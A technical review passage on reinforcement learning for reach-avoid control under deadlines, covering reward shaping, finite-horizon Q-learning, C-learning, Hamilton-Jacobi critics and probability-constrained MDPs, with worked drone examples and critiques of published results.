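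$$0.8 + 0.1 \times (0.8 \times 10) = 1.6 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.7 + 0.1 \times (0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 9) = 1.67.$$

A learner that maximises this reward would choose Y and be late more often.

### Paying the reward back

Liu and colleagues propose subtracting the progress reward after arrival. Until the controller reaches the target, its reward at each step is the decrease in its distance to the target. It receives 10 when it first arrives. They then subtract the sum of the earlier progress rewards gradually over the rest of the run, so that every on-time run should total exactly 10. If the controller arrives only at the last step, they subtract the whole sum at once. They treat a collision like a failure to arrive.

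Their formula sets the instalment at step $t$ to $R/(N - t + 1)$. The divisor shrinks as $t$ grows, so the instalments get larger. If the controller arrives at step $k$, they add up to

$$R \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N-k}\right),$$

which equals $R$ only if one step is left. To repay exactly $R$, the controller must fix the divisor at arrival, at the number of steps then left, $N - k$. The proof that every on-time run earns 10 requires this version. The table shows the totals for the chain, first with the progress reward and then with the payback.

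| Arrival at step | Progress reward, original formula | Progress reward, last difference included | Payback, printed divisor | Payback, divisor fixed at arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 10 |

With the printed divisor, the controller loses a point for arriving as early as it can, and it loses more when the deadline is longer. If it arrives at step 10 of 30, it loses about 3.6 times what it earned.

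The payback also makes the reward depend on the past, because the instalments depend on what the controller earned before arrival. Liu and colleagues therefore define an augmented model, the R-MDP, whose state contains the original state, the number of steps left, a flag for arrival, and an array of past rewards with one entry per step of the deadline. This augmented state is smaller than a record of all past states, which some earlier methods require, but it still has 35 components for a system with three state variables and a deadline of 30 steps. A single number, the amount the controller still owes, could replace the array, since dividing it by the number of steps left gives equal instalments.

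### A potential that depends on the remaining time

A simpler correction had existed since 2017, when Marek Grześ extended potential-based shaping to episodes that end. The potential must be zero in every terminal state, a condition that *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates. A deadline makes any state terminal once time runs out, so the potential must be zero at the last step even if it was not zero in the same state earlier. The potential therefore depends on time, as *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) observes.

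With the remaining time in the state, this is easy to arrange. Write the potential as $\Phi_n(s)$, set it to zero when $n = 0$ and whenever $s$ is in $G$ or $B$, and use the shaping reward

$$F = \Phi_{n-1}(s') - \Phi_n(s).$$

Over any run, these rewards add up to $-\Phi_N(s_0)$, whether the run succeeds, enters $B$ or runs out of time. If the only other reward is 1 on entering $G$, the expected total for a policy $\pi$ is

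$$P^\pi_{s_0}(T_G \le N,\ T_G < T_B) - \Phi_N(s_0),$$

so shaping does not change which policy is best. For policies X and Y, let $\Phi_n(s) = -0.1\,d(s)$ before the deadline. Every run now collects 1 in shaping rewards, including a failed run, which receives the missing part at the last step. The expected totals become 1.8 for X and 1.7 for Y, in the right order.

The payback reward comes from a potential of this kind, namely the progress reward that the controller has received and not yet repaid. This potential starts at zero, changes by the shaping reward at every step, and ends at zero if the instalments are correct. But it depends on the path so far, and Bahrpeyma stresses that a guarantee for such a potential applies only to a model whose state contains everything the potential depends on. The potential $\Phi_n(s)$ depends only on the original state and the remaining time, so the state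 has four components instead of 35 in the example above. Hoshino and Nakahira's exact sum of rewards likewise adds only the remaining time to the state.

Although shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* emphasises that how quickly an algorithm learns depends on the potential. The ideal choice before the deadline is $\Phi_n(s) = V_n(s)$, the best success probability. The expected shaped reward for an action is then the action's value minus the value of the best action, so it is zero for the best action and negative for every other. In the cautious/gamble example, the cautious action earns 0 on average with two steps left, and the gamble earns $0.6 - 0.72 = -0.12$. With one step left, the gamble earns 0 and the cautious action earns $0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3$. The learner can therefore use the average immediate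 reward to determine when to switch from the cautious action to the gamble.

$V_n$ is unknown before training, so a designer must start from a guess and may want to improve it during training. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved that the potential may change during learning, as long as each reward uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training, again setting it to zero in terminal states.

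This kind of change differs from dependence on remaining time, where the function $\Phi_n(s)$ can stay the same throughout training even though its value changes during each run. A potential that changes between runs needs more care in algorithms that reuse stored transitions. Bahrpeyma warns that the cancellation fails if the program updates only one of the two terms in a stored reward. Updating both with the current potential preserves the cancellation, but the learner's reward then changes slightly after every update.

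Some useful hints do not have the form of a potential. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward into a potential that also depends on the action and the time. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Paniz Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the best policy. Their method reduces the extra reward during training until only the original reward remains.

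### The PAC lemma

Liu and colleagues derive a guarantee from a second version of their reward, in which every successful run earns 10 in total and every failed run earns −10. (This version uses the same divisor and needs the same correction.) If a policy succeeds with probability $P$, its expected total is then

$$V = 10P - 10(1 - P) = 20P - 10.$$

A policy with a higher expected reward therefore has a higher success probability, and a gap of $\epsilon$ in expected reward corresponds to a gap of $\epsilon/20$ in success probability. The lemma combines this with a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee. If a learning algorithm finds, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a policy whose expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best, then with at least that probability the policy's chance of success is within $\epsilon/20$ of the best. For example, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta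 = 0.05$, the policy's chance of success is within 5 percentage points of the best with probability at least 95%.

The lemma is correct if the totals are exactly 10 and −10, but it only converts values into success probabilities. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the value is already the success probability, so no conversion is necessary. The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that the algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the best value.

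For this, they use delayed Gaussian process Q-learning (DGPQ), an algorithm for continuous states and a finite set of actions. Its original theorem covers discounted problems without a deadline. They adapt it by replacing the range of values in the discounted problem with the range for $N$ steps, and conclude that the number of samples is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$, that range and a covering number, which is the number of small regions needed to cover the state space. They use the covering number of the original state space, but the algorithm learns in the R-MDP, whose array of past rewards can make the covering number grow exponentially with the deadline, so the polynomial bound may be far less favourable than it looks.

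### Results on two control tasks

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues train controllers with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The first task, which has three state variables, is to turn a DC motor to a given position. The second, which has six, is to control the orientation of a rigid body such as a satellite. They compare the payback reward with two others. One rewards the controller at each step according to how well its run satisfies a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on measured quantities over time. The other depends on the distances to the target and the obstacle. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the target on time without a collision.

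| Task | Deadline in steps | Payback reward | Temporal-logic reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, reach-avoid | 15 | 86.5 | 76.1 | 5.9 |
| Motor, reach-avoid | 20 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 9.4 |
| Motor, reach-avoid | 30 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 16.0 |
| Orientation, reach only | 15 | 63.6 | 51.5 | 8.8 |
| Orientation, reach only | 20 | 81.6 | 76.1 | 7.8 |
| Orientation, reach only | 30 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 10.2 |
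| Orientation, reach-avoid | 15 | 62.7 | 54.0 | 7.0 |
| Orientation, reach-avoid | 20 | 81.0 | 70.4 | 7.9 |
| Orientation, reach-avoid | 30 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 9.0 |

The payback reward does best in every row. On the motor, its lead over the temporal-logic reward is about 10 points with the shortest deadline and almost zero with the longest. Liu and colleagues explain that the controllers trained with temporal logic are fast enough that they rarely miss a long deadline. On the motor with a deadline of 30, training was slightly faster with the temporal-logic reward. They suggest this may be because the R-MDP has a larger state.

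These results do not show that rewarding speed produces the wrong policy. The proposed way to find the best possible result for the motor is to try sequences of actions from each starting state, which makes sense only if the system is deterministic. In a deterministic system, the fastest safe policy also meets every deadline that can be met. A controller that is on time from 76.1% of the starting states is therefore not the fastest possible, since another is on time from 86.5%. Either the fastest policy does not maximize the temporal-logic reward, or the algorithm had not found that policy. The payback reward may have a real advantage, but if so, the advantage is in learning. The experiments do not test random arrival times, where the goals of speed and punctuality diverge.

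They also don't compare the payback with an ordinary potential that becomes zero at the deadline. That comparison would be the most informative, because such a potential gives the same best policy with a much smaller state.

The obstacle in the orientation task also has little effect. The target is a ball of radius 0.8 around the origin, and the obstacle, which is the unsafe set, is a ball of radius 0.3 centred 0.2 from the origin. As specified, the obstacle lies entirely inside the target, although Liu and colleagues describe it as being on the way to the target. A controller that moves in small steps reaches the target before the obstacle, which may explain why the payback results with and without the obstacle differ by less than one point.

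A separate experiment applies DGPQ to a motor with six possible control inputs and a deadline of 100 steps. The success rate over 50 random starting states peaks at 98% after seven training episodes, and Liu and colleagues conclude that this validates the lemma with $\delta = 0.05$ and a permitted gap of 5 points. But 49 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 89% to almost 100%, at 95% confidence. The rate also fluctuates after the peak, so the peak probably overstates the policy's quality. The probability $1 - \delta$ in the lemma refers to repeated training runs, but the published curve does not give a success rate across runs.

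## Learning the success probability for each remaining time

If the state includes the remaining time and the only reward is an undiscounted 1 for entering $G$, a policy's expected total reward equals its success probability. A learning algorithm can estimate this probability from observed transitions, without knowing the model. Q-learning, a classic algorithm of this kind, estimates the value of each action in each state. With a deadline, it needs a separate estimate for each number of steps left.

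### A table for each number of steps left

For a state $s$ outside $G$ and $B$, let $Q_n(s,a)$ be the highest success probability with $n$ steps left if the controller's next action is $a$. Then $V_n(s) = \max_a Q_n(s,a)$. Suppose the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the system moves to $s'$. For each $n \ge 1$, the program computes a sample value

$$y_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' \in G, \\ 0 & \text{if } s' \in B, \\ \max_{a'} Q_{n-1}(s',a') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

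with $Q_0 = 0$, and moves its estimate a little towards it:

$$Q_n(s,a) \leftarrow Q_n(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(y_n - Q_n(s,a)\big).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) gives this update for general rewards.

One transition can update the estimates for every $n$, because the wind and the motors act the same way however much time is left. For example, the hovering drone's cautious action moves it to the pad with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it in place. If all estimates are already correct and $\alpha = 0.1$, a single cautious attempt changes them as follows.

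| Steps left | Estimate for cautious | After a failed attempt | After a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.708 | 0.748 |
| 3 | 0.804 | 0.7956 | 0.8236 |

After a failed attempt, the sample values are 0, 0.6 and 0.72, the values of hovering with 0, 1 and 2 steps left. A failure therefore lowers the estimate most when no time remains for another attempt. Attempts fail with probability 0.7 and succeed with probability 0.3, so the expected change in each row is zero.

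An ordinary Q-learner that treats each pair of state and remaining time as an unrelated state would update only one of these rows. Harada (1997) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Time* that this is inefficient because it ignores known structure. With a deadline of 40 steps, the update above gets 40 samples from each transition instead of one. Reusing transitions this way is valid only if the transition probabilities do not depend on the time. For example, if a storm is due at three o'clock, a calm flight at two is weak evidence about the same flight at three.

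The estimates converge in order of $n$. The sample values for $Q_1$ are all 0 or 1 and do not depend on any other estimate, so $Q_1$ converges if the controller keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed. The sample values for $Q_2$ then become reliable, and so on up to $Q_N$. *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon* defines an early algorithm of this type, and *Finite Horizon Q-learning* (2021) proves convergence. In tests on random MDPs, the learned values were close to those from backward recursion, and the best actions generally differed between stages.

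This order also helps when a table is too large and the program must use a fitted function. Ordinary Q-learning can then diverge, because each estimate partly depends on itself. For example, suppose the estimated value is a weight $w$ in state $s$ and $2w$ in state $s'$, and the program sees only unrewarded transitions from $s$ to $s'$. Without a discount, each update moves $w$ towards $2w$, so $w$ grows without limit unless it starts at 0. With a separate weight for each $n$, the update moves $w_n$ towards $2w_{n-1}$. Since $w_0 = 0$, the weight $w_1$ settles at 0, followed by $w_2$ and so on.

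Stability does not guarantee accuracy. If $w_1$ had a persistent error of 0.01, $w_8$ would be wrong by 1.28. This is the same exponential growth as in the error bound for fitted value iteration.

Each transition requires $N$ updates, although a program can do them in parallel. When evaluating a fixed policy, the program can skip most values of $n$ by adding up rewards over blocks of steps. De Asis and colleagues calculate that, for a deadline of 100 and blocks of 10, this takes 19 operations per step instead of 100. This shortcut doesn't work for finding the best policy, because the best action may change at any $n$ and the program needs $Q_n$ to find it.

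### When the controller cannot see the clock

Many programs end each run after a fixed number of steps but leave the remaining time out of the state. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that situations differing only in the time left then look identical, so the end of a run looks random. Its apparent probability also depends on the policy. If runs last $T$ steps, a controller that never leaves its starting state sees the run end there with probability $1/T$ at each step, while one that leaves at once sees a probability of zero.

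This confusion gives positive values to states from which success is impossible. Suppose a drone moves along a row of cells, one cell per step and without wind, in runs of three steps. Assume it visits each cell equally often with three, two and one steps left. For a cell not next to the pad, a third of the updates come from the last step of a run and use the value 0, while the rest use the value of the next cell. The learned values at distances of one to four cells are therefore 1, 2/3, 4/9 and 8/27, whereas the correct values with three steps left are 1, 1, 1 and 0.

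Pardo and colleagues observed this leak in a grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners and a small penalty for every move. Without the clock, the controller always headed for the nearest reward, even when it could not arrive in time, whereas with the clock it stayed where it was in such cases. Methods that learn only from the total reward of complete runs avoid this leak, but they still need the clock to learn a policy that depends on the time left.

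In another of their examples, a reach-avoid problem with a deadline, a car in a queue must reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5, while overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. Backward recursion shows that the driver should overtake only on the last step when one place from the exit. When two places away, the driver should overtake with two or three steps left but stay in the queue with four. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, learned to switch in this way when the remaining time was an input. Without that input, PPO settled on different fixed strategies in different training runs.

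They also tested PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, most of which reward movement rather than arrival at a target. Adding the remaining time improved the results on several tasks, especially without a discount, where standard PPO often diverged.

If a task has no deadline and the programmer limits the length of training runs only to collect more varied experience, treating a time-out as failure is a mistake, because the system could have continued. The program should use the estimated value of the last state instead of 0. With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained in runs of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The correction also made learning from stored transitions more reliable. Without it, stored transitions that treat time-outs as failures become misleading, because time-outs occur in different states as the policy changes.

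In a reach-avoid problem, running out of time is a failure, so the value is 0 when the deadline passes before the drone reaches the target. The value should not be set to 0 just because a training run ends. For example, if the deadline is 40 steps and the program resets the drone after 10, the last transition before the reset should still update $Q_{40}$ from $Q_{39}$ at the state the drone had reached. The update for separate values of $n$ does this automatically, so training runs can be much shorter than the deadline.

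### Finding the target at all

The length of training runs also affects how often an untrained controller reaches $G$, and so how often it receives the only reward. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counted how often an untrained controller reached its goal within 20,000 steps, using different time limits for each run. The time limit strongly affected this count, and higher counts went with better performance after training. The paper recommends tuning the time limit used in training rather than treating it as part of the task.

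An example shows why a limit that is too short or too long is bad. Suppose an untrained drone either reaches the pad at step 10, with probability 0.1, or drifts away for good. With a limit of 9 steps, it never arrives. With a limit of 10, 20,000 steps of training contain 2,000 runs and about 200 arrivals. With a limit of 100, the same training contains only about 22 arrivals, because most runs continue for 90 useless steps after the drone has drifted away.

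### One network for every goal and deadline

Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, get more information from failed runs. A run that misses its goal has still reached other states, and the program can use these as goals in training. The method learns the probability of reaching a goal $g$ within $n$ steps, for every $g$ and $n$, with a single neural network. In the present notation,

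$$Q_n(s,a,g) = E\Big[\max_{a'} Q_{n-1}(s',a',g)\Big]$$

if $s$ does not satisfy the goal and $n \ge 1$. The value is 1 if $s$ satisfies the goal, and 0 if it does not and $n = 0$. Unsafe states end the run with value 0.

Because the network takes $n$ as an input, it uses the same weights for all deadlines. The stability argument of De Asis and colleagues assumes separate weights, so it does not apply here. Naderian and colleagues instead compute the sample values $y$ with an older copy of the network, which they refresh periodically. They train the network's output $q$ to minimise the cross-entropy

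$$-\big[\,y \log q + (1-y)\log(1-q)\,\big],$$

whose average over random next states is smallest when $q$ equals the mean of $y$. They prefer this to the squared error because a single random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the cross-entropy but not of the squared error. This matters less than they suggest. The bias of the squared error is the variance of $y$, which does not depend on $q$, so it has no effect on the direction in which training moves the network.

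For each stored transition, the program chooses a goal and a deadline. In a deterministic system, it picks the goal from states reached later in the same run, a technique called hindsight experience replay. In a random system, this would overestimate the probability of success. Suppose a gust carries the drone onto a certain roof with probability 0.1. If the program chose the roof as a goal only after runs that ended there, every sample for that goal would be a success, and the estimate would be close to 1. For random systems, Naderian and colleagues therefore choose the goal independently of the run, from those close enough to reach in $n$ steps. They also set $y$ to 0 if the next state is too far from the goal for the time left. This requires a known distance that can shrink by at most one per step.

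The deadline can also be any number, since the transition is equally informative for all deadlines. Naderian and colleagues say that they favour short deadlines early in training, which makes sense because the values for long deadlines build on those for short ones. However, their printed formula gives deadline $n$ a probability proportional to $n^{-\kappa i/I}$ in episode $i$ of $I$, for a positive constant $\kappa$, so the choice is uniform at the start and favours short deadlines at the end. Replacing $i/I$ with $1 - i/I$ would make the formula match their description. In a test on a robot arm, choosing deadlines uniformly worked about as well as their scheme.

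#### Choosing between speed and reliability

The user can choose a deadline after training, without retraining. In one experiment, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 7 by 5 cells with two holes. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. With 6 steps, the minimum for the crossing, the learned policy takes the direct path past the holes. With 24 steps, it takes a longer, safer path around them. Two existing methods that ignore the deadline each learned only one path.

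Naderian and colleagues report that C-learning did not always find the safe path, and they suspect that exploration favours the direct one. They judge its results on the lake by the agent's most likely path and do not compare the learned probabilities with exact ones. Backward recursion could have computed the exact probabilities almost instantly, since the lake has only 35 cells.

Users who have no particular deadline can instead pick a fraction, such as 0.9. The program then finds the shortest deadline whose success probability is at least that fraction of the highest success probability over a range of deadlines. For the hovering drone with deadlines up to 10 steps, the highest probability is 0.984, and the shortest deadline with at least 90% of it is 5 steps, with a probability of 0.904.

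The rule does not suit a fixed deadline if the program reapplies it at every step, because the chosen deadline then never gets closer. The drone always acts as if it had 5 steps left, so it never takes the final gamble, and its chance of success within 5 steps is only 0.832. To reach 0.904, the controller must choose the deadline once and count down.

This rule also turns the learned values into a policy that Naderian and colleagues can compare with methods without a deadline. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

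| Task | C-learning | Hindsight replay | Supervised goal-reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with limited steering | 86.2 | 51.3 | 79.7 |
| Robot arm moving a block | 99.3 | 98.3 | not applied |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 39.8 | 22.0 | not applied |

C-learning also found shorter paths in all three tasks. Naderian and colleagues attribute its performance to a larger difference between the values of good and bad actions. Suppose the best action leads to the goal in 5 steps and another in 7. With a discount factor of 0.99, their values are 0.951 and 0.932, so a small error can reverse their order. With a deadline of 5 steps, their success probabilities are 1 and 0. A variant of the method that took a discount factor as input instead of a deadline reached only 30% of the goals in the car task, which supports this explanation.

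The argument is weaker for random systems, where success probabilities can be close together. The car task is deterministic, and the table reports whether the controller reaches the goal, not whether it meets a deadline chosen by the user. The results therefore support C-learning as a way to reach goals but provide little evidence about how accurate its probabilities are.

### Methods that drop the deadline

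Some later methods learn a value that depends on the state alone. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) estimates a reach-avoid probability from a simulator, using the value 1 in the target, 0 in the avoid set and the estimated value of the next state elsewhere. It also extends this update to neural networks. Without a deadline, the estimates have no fixed starting point such as $Q_0 = 0$. If a run can continue forever without entering either set, the underlying equation may have several solutions, as in the earlier example of the drone that can wait.

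*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* uses an equation that is a contraction, meaning that each update shrinks the distance between any two value functions by at least a fixed factor. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution. Like the expected discounted reward for arrival, this solution is only a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability.

An older line of work deals with deterministic systems, where the question is whether the controller can succeed at all. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two sets by functions $\ell$ and $b$. The function $\ell(s)$ is negative inside the target and positive outside it, while $b(s)$ is positive inside the avoid set and negative outside it. Both can be signed distances in metres. A run $s_0, s_1, \dots$ has the payoff

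$$\min_{k \ge 0}\; \max\Big\{\ell(s_k),\; \max_{j \le k} b(s_j)\Big\}.$$

The payoff is negative exactly when the run enters the target without first entering the avoid set, so the controller minimises it. For example, if a drone gets 2 metres inside the edge of the pad and never comes within 5 metres of closed airspace before then, its payoff is at most −2. If it instead passes 1 metre from closed airspace on the way and then stays on the pad, its payoff is −1.

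Let $M(s)$ be the best payoff from $s$. The equation that it satisfies is not a contraction, since taking maxima and minima need not reduce the difference between two estimates. Hsu and colleagues therefore introduce a discount:

$$M(s) = \gamma \max\Big\{\min\big\{\min_a M(s'_a),\, \ell(s)\big\},\, b(s)\Big\} + (1-\gamma)\max\{\ell(s), b(s)\},$$

where $s'_a$ is the state that follows when the controller takes action $a$ in $s$. The last term corresponds to a run that ends immediately. Each update now shrinks the difference between two estimates by at least the factor $\gamma$, so Q-learning on a finite grid converges under the usual conditions. (Their printed Q-learning rule takes a maximum over the next actions, but the equation requires a minimum.)

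They prove that the controller can succeed from every state where the discounted $M$ is negative, and that the set of these states grows towards the full reach-avoid set as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose $\ell$ is −1 on the pad and $k$ at a distance of $k$ moves, and closed airspace is far away. The drone can reach the pad from any distance, but the discounted $M$ is negative only up to 3 moves from the pad with $\gamma = 0.9$, and up to 13 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The discount excludes distant states, much as a deadline would, but the cut-off depends on the choice of $\ell$.

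The number $M(s)$ is a margin, not a probability. Its sign predicts success (negative) or failure (positive), and its size has the units of $\ell$ and $b$, so switching from metres to centimetres makes it 100 times larger. Averaging margins over random outcomes does not give a success probability either. If a run has a margin of −10 with probability 0.4 and +1 with probability 0.6, the mean is −3.4, which would count as success even though most runs fail.

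The margin has an advantage in training because distances give the learner information before it has ever reached the target. In a simple navigation task, Hsu and colleagues found that rewarding arrival and penalizing collisions worked well only if the penalty was large enough, whereas their own method needed no such penalty.

Their proof covers the exact solution, but a neural network only approximates it. The network predicted success where the learned policy failed at a rate of 6% to 8% for a simple car, 20% for a simulated lunar lander and 23% for a pursuit game between two cars. Hsu and colleagues therefore simulate the learned policy from the current state and use the outcome instead of the network's prediction. If the system is deterministic and the simulator is accurate, one run removes all false predictions of success. In a random system, one run shows only one possible outcome,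 so the user would need many runs.

### Learning from runs and from the differential equation

Hoshino and Nakahira keep both the random outcomes and the deadline. They train neural networks first on sampled runs alone, then on both the runs and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for the continuous-time problem. The runs show which states lead to success, and the equation can correct the values in states the runs rarely visit.

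The method is an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network, the actor, chooses the control and another, the critic, estimates its value. Hoshino and Nakahira use twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), which trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating the value. Each critic minimises

$$w_1 L_{\text{run}} + w_2 L_{\text{eq}} + w_3 L_{\text{bd}}.$$

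The first loss $L_{\text{run}}$ is the usual squared difference between the critic's estimate and the sample value from a transition. To compute $L_{\text{eq}}$, the program substitutes the critic into the differential equation at randomly chosen states and times and squares the mismatch. $L_{\text{bd}}$ is the squared difference between the critic's estimate and the required value at randomly chosen points at the deadline and on the edges of the two sets. Training starts with $L_{\text{run}}$ and gradually adds the other two losses.

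#### A test with a known answer

In the first test, a particle moves on a line with a controlled velocity between −1 and 1, plus standard Brownian noise. It must reach the point 2 within 2 units of time, and there is no avoid set. The best control is always 1, and the success probability has an exact formula, which gives 0.63 from position 0.

Hoshino and Nakahira compared three methods, with ten training runs each. TD3 alone found a good policy every time, but its value estimates were less accurate than the other methods' estimates in their successful runs. Training on the equation and boundary conditions alone produced good policies in four runs and failed in six. The combined method succeeded in all ten runs and was about as accurate as those four successful runs. In this test, its weights moved from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1), mostly during the first half of the 200,000 updates.

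The failed training runs had small losses, with equation losses no larger than those of the successful runs and similar boundary losses. A wrong function can still fit the equation. For example, a critic that is zero everywhere satisfies it exactly, since all its derivatives are zero, and has the right value at the deadline outside the target. The only condition it violates is on the edge of the target, where the value should be 1. The failed critics were not exactly of this kind, but Hoshino and Nakahira describe them as nearly trivial. Sampled runs that reached the target contradicted these critics' low values. The loss $L_{\text{run}}$, computed afterwards for all the networks, was much larger for the failed training runs than for the others.

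Hoshino and Nakahira also prove that the critic is close to the success probability of the learned policy if the average errors in the equation and on the boundary are small enough and the critic is sufficiently smooth. The failed runs suggest that this bound guarantees little at the loss levels reached in practice. The bound contains an unspecified constant and converts average errors into a worst-case error, so it can be loose even when the measured losses look small.

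The test supports using runs to guide training on the equation. It does not show whether the method can learn a policy that changes with the remaining time, because the best control here is the same at every position and time.

#### A drifting car

The second test is a simulated car that must enter a controlled drift, in which it slides sideways at a steady angle. Seven variables describe the car: its position and heading relative to the road, two velocities, its rate of rotation, the steering angle and the road friction. The remaining time is the eighth variable. The target is a region around the steady drift, and the avoid set includes leaving the road and spinning out. The controls are the steering rate and the driving force.

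When training started from states spread over the whole space, most runs ended without reaching the target, and TD3 made little progress. Hoshino and Nakahira therefore used a curriculum. For the first million updates, the car started close to the steady drift, with the spread of starting states at 0.4 of its final size. It could then reach the target often enough for the policy to learn to correct small deviations. From then until 5 million updates, the starting states covered the full range. In 60% of these runs, they varied only within one of two planes, either the car's position and heading or its sideways slip and rotation. In the rest, they varied over the whole space. A car starting further away only had to reach a state from which the policy had already learned to recover.

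The program then introduced the equation into training in stages. At first, it checked the equation mainly at states from stored runs, because enforcing it everywhere often made training unstable. Once the policy's performance had settled, the program gradually added more points from the rest of the space. A language-model coding agent chose the weights and other settings for each stage after seeing the results of earlier attempts. In this test, the weight on $L_{\text{run}}$ stayed at 1 in every stage.

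The time left at the start of each run also affected training. With TD3 alone, starting every run with the full time $T$ gave better control than starting with a random time between 0 and $T$. But when the equation was added, starting every run with the full time made the critic collapse. In those runs, the critic was trained on short remaining times only in states that the car had reached late in a run, whereas the program checked the equation over a much wider range of states and times. Random starting times brought the two sets of samples closer together, so Hoshino and Nakahira started with the full time and switched to random times when they added the equation. Assigning new remaining times to stored transitions, as C-learning does, would also cover the missing combinations, since the car's dynamics do not depend on the deadline.

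To measure accuracy, they simulated each trained policy from many states and compared its success rate with the critic's estimate.

| Training | Mean squared error | Typical error in probability |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, full starting time | 0.0657 | 0.256 |
| TD3, random starting time | 0.0636 | 0.252 |
| Combined method, 10 million updates | 0.0617 | 0.248 |
| Combined method, 15 million updates | 0.0586 | 0.242 |

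The last column is the square root of the mean squared error. From the first row to the last, the mean squared error falls by 11%, but the typical error falls by only about 1.4 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from the repeated search for good settings and from longer training, since the combined method started from a TD3 network that had already had 5 million updates.

The results varied by region, which the average does not show. TD3's estimates were more accurate near the states that its policy visited, but the combined method did better further away, where the equation supplied information that the runs did not. In the most distant group, all four critics had smaller errors, because success was nearly impossible from many of those states and a value close to zero was easy to learn.

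An error of 0.24 is too large for decisions that depend on the exact risk. If the critic gives a value of 0.8, the true probability could easily be below 0.6. The critic can still help compare controls and show roughly where recovery is possible, but simulating the policy repeatedly from a given state gives a far more accurate probability.

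## Limiting the risk of the unsafe set separately

The hovering drone does best by gambling on its last step only because a trespass and a late arrival count as the same failure in a single reach-avoid probability. A user who considers a trespass much worse has to include that preference in the problem formulation.

### A cap, a penalty or a floor

The most direct way is to cap the probability of a trespass at some level $c$:

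$$\max_\pi \; P^\pi_s(T_G \le N,\ T_G < T_B) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P^\pi_s(T_B \le N,\ T_B < T_G) \le c.$$

Suppose $c = 0.1$ and $N = 3$. The best policy is cautious twice and then gambles with probability $q$. It succeeds with probability $0.657 + 0.147q$ and trespasses with probability $0.196q$. The cap limits $q$ to 0.51, which gives a success probability of 0.732. A policy that never randomises must always be cautious, because even a single gamble planned for the last step has a risk of 0.196, which exceeds the cap. Its success probability is therefore 0.657.

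This problem is a constrained MDP, and for a finite model a linear program solves it. Its unknowns $x_n(s,a)$ are the probabilities that the drone is in state $s$ with $n$ steps left and takes action $a$. The program solves

$$\max \sum_{n,s,a} x_n(s,a)\, P(G \mid s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{n,s,a} x_n(s,a)\, P(B \mid s,a) \le c,$$

with further constraints that make the probability of being in each state equal to the probability of arriving there. The policy takes each action in proportion to $x_n(s,a)$. Since the cap adds only one constraint to those that describe the drone's movement, some best policy randomises in at most one combination of state and remaining time. In the example, that is hovering with one step left.

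A simpler approach is to use a penalty, so that the controller maximises the success probability minus $\lambda$ times the trespass probability. Backward recursion solves this problem if $V_n(s) = -\lambda$ for $s$ in $B$. A penalty suits a user who can say how bad a trespass is. With $\lambda = 2$, for example, preventing one trespass is worth as much as turning two late arrivals into successes.

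Finding a penalty that meets a given cap is harder. On its last step, the drone gambles if $0.6 - 0.4\lambda > 0.3$, which means $\lambda < 0.75$. Its risk is 0.196 when $\lambda$ is below 0.75 and 0 when it is above. At exactly 0.75, every $q$ is equally good, including those that break the cap, so no penalty makes the policy with $q = 0.51$ the only optimal one.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discusses this trade-off and uses a primal-dual algorithm to search for $\lambda$. Such an algorithm raises the penalty while the risk is above the cap and lowers it while the risk is below. For the hovering drone, $\lambda$ would move back and forth around 0.75, and the policy would switch between gambling and not gambling on the last step. It would gamble in about 51% of the updates, so the risk averaged over all updates would be right, but the final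 policy would be either too risky or too cautious.

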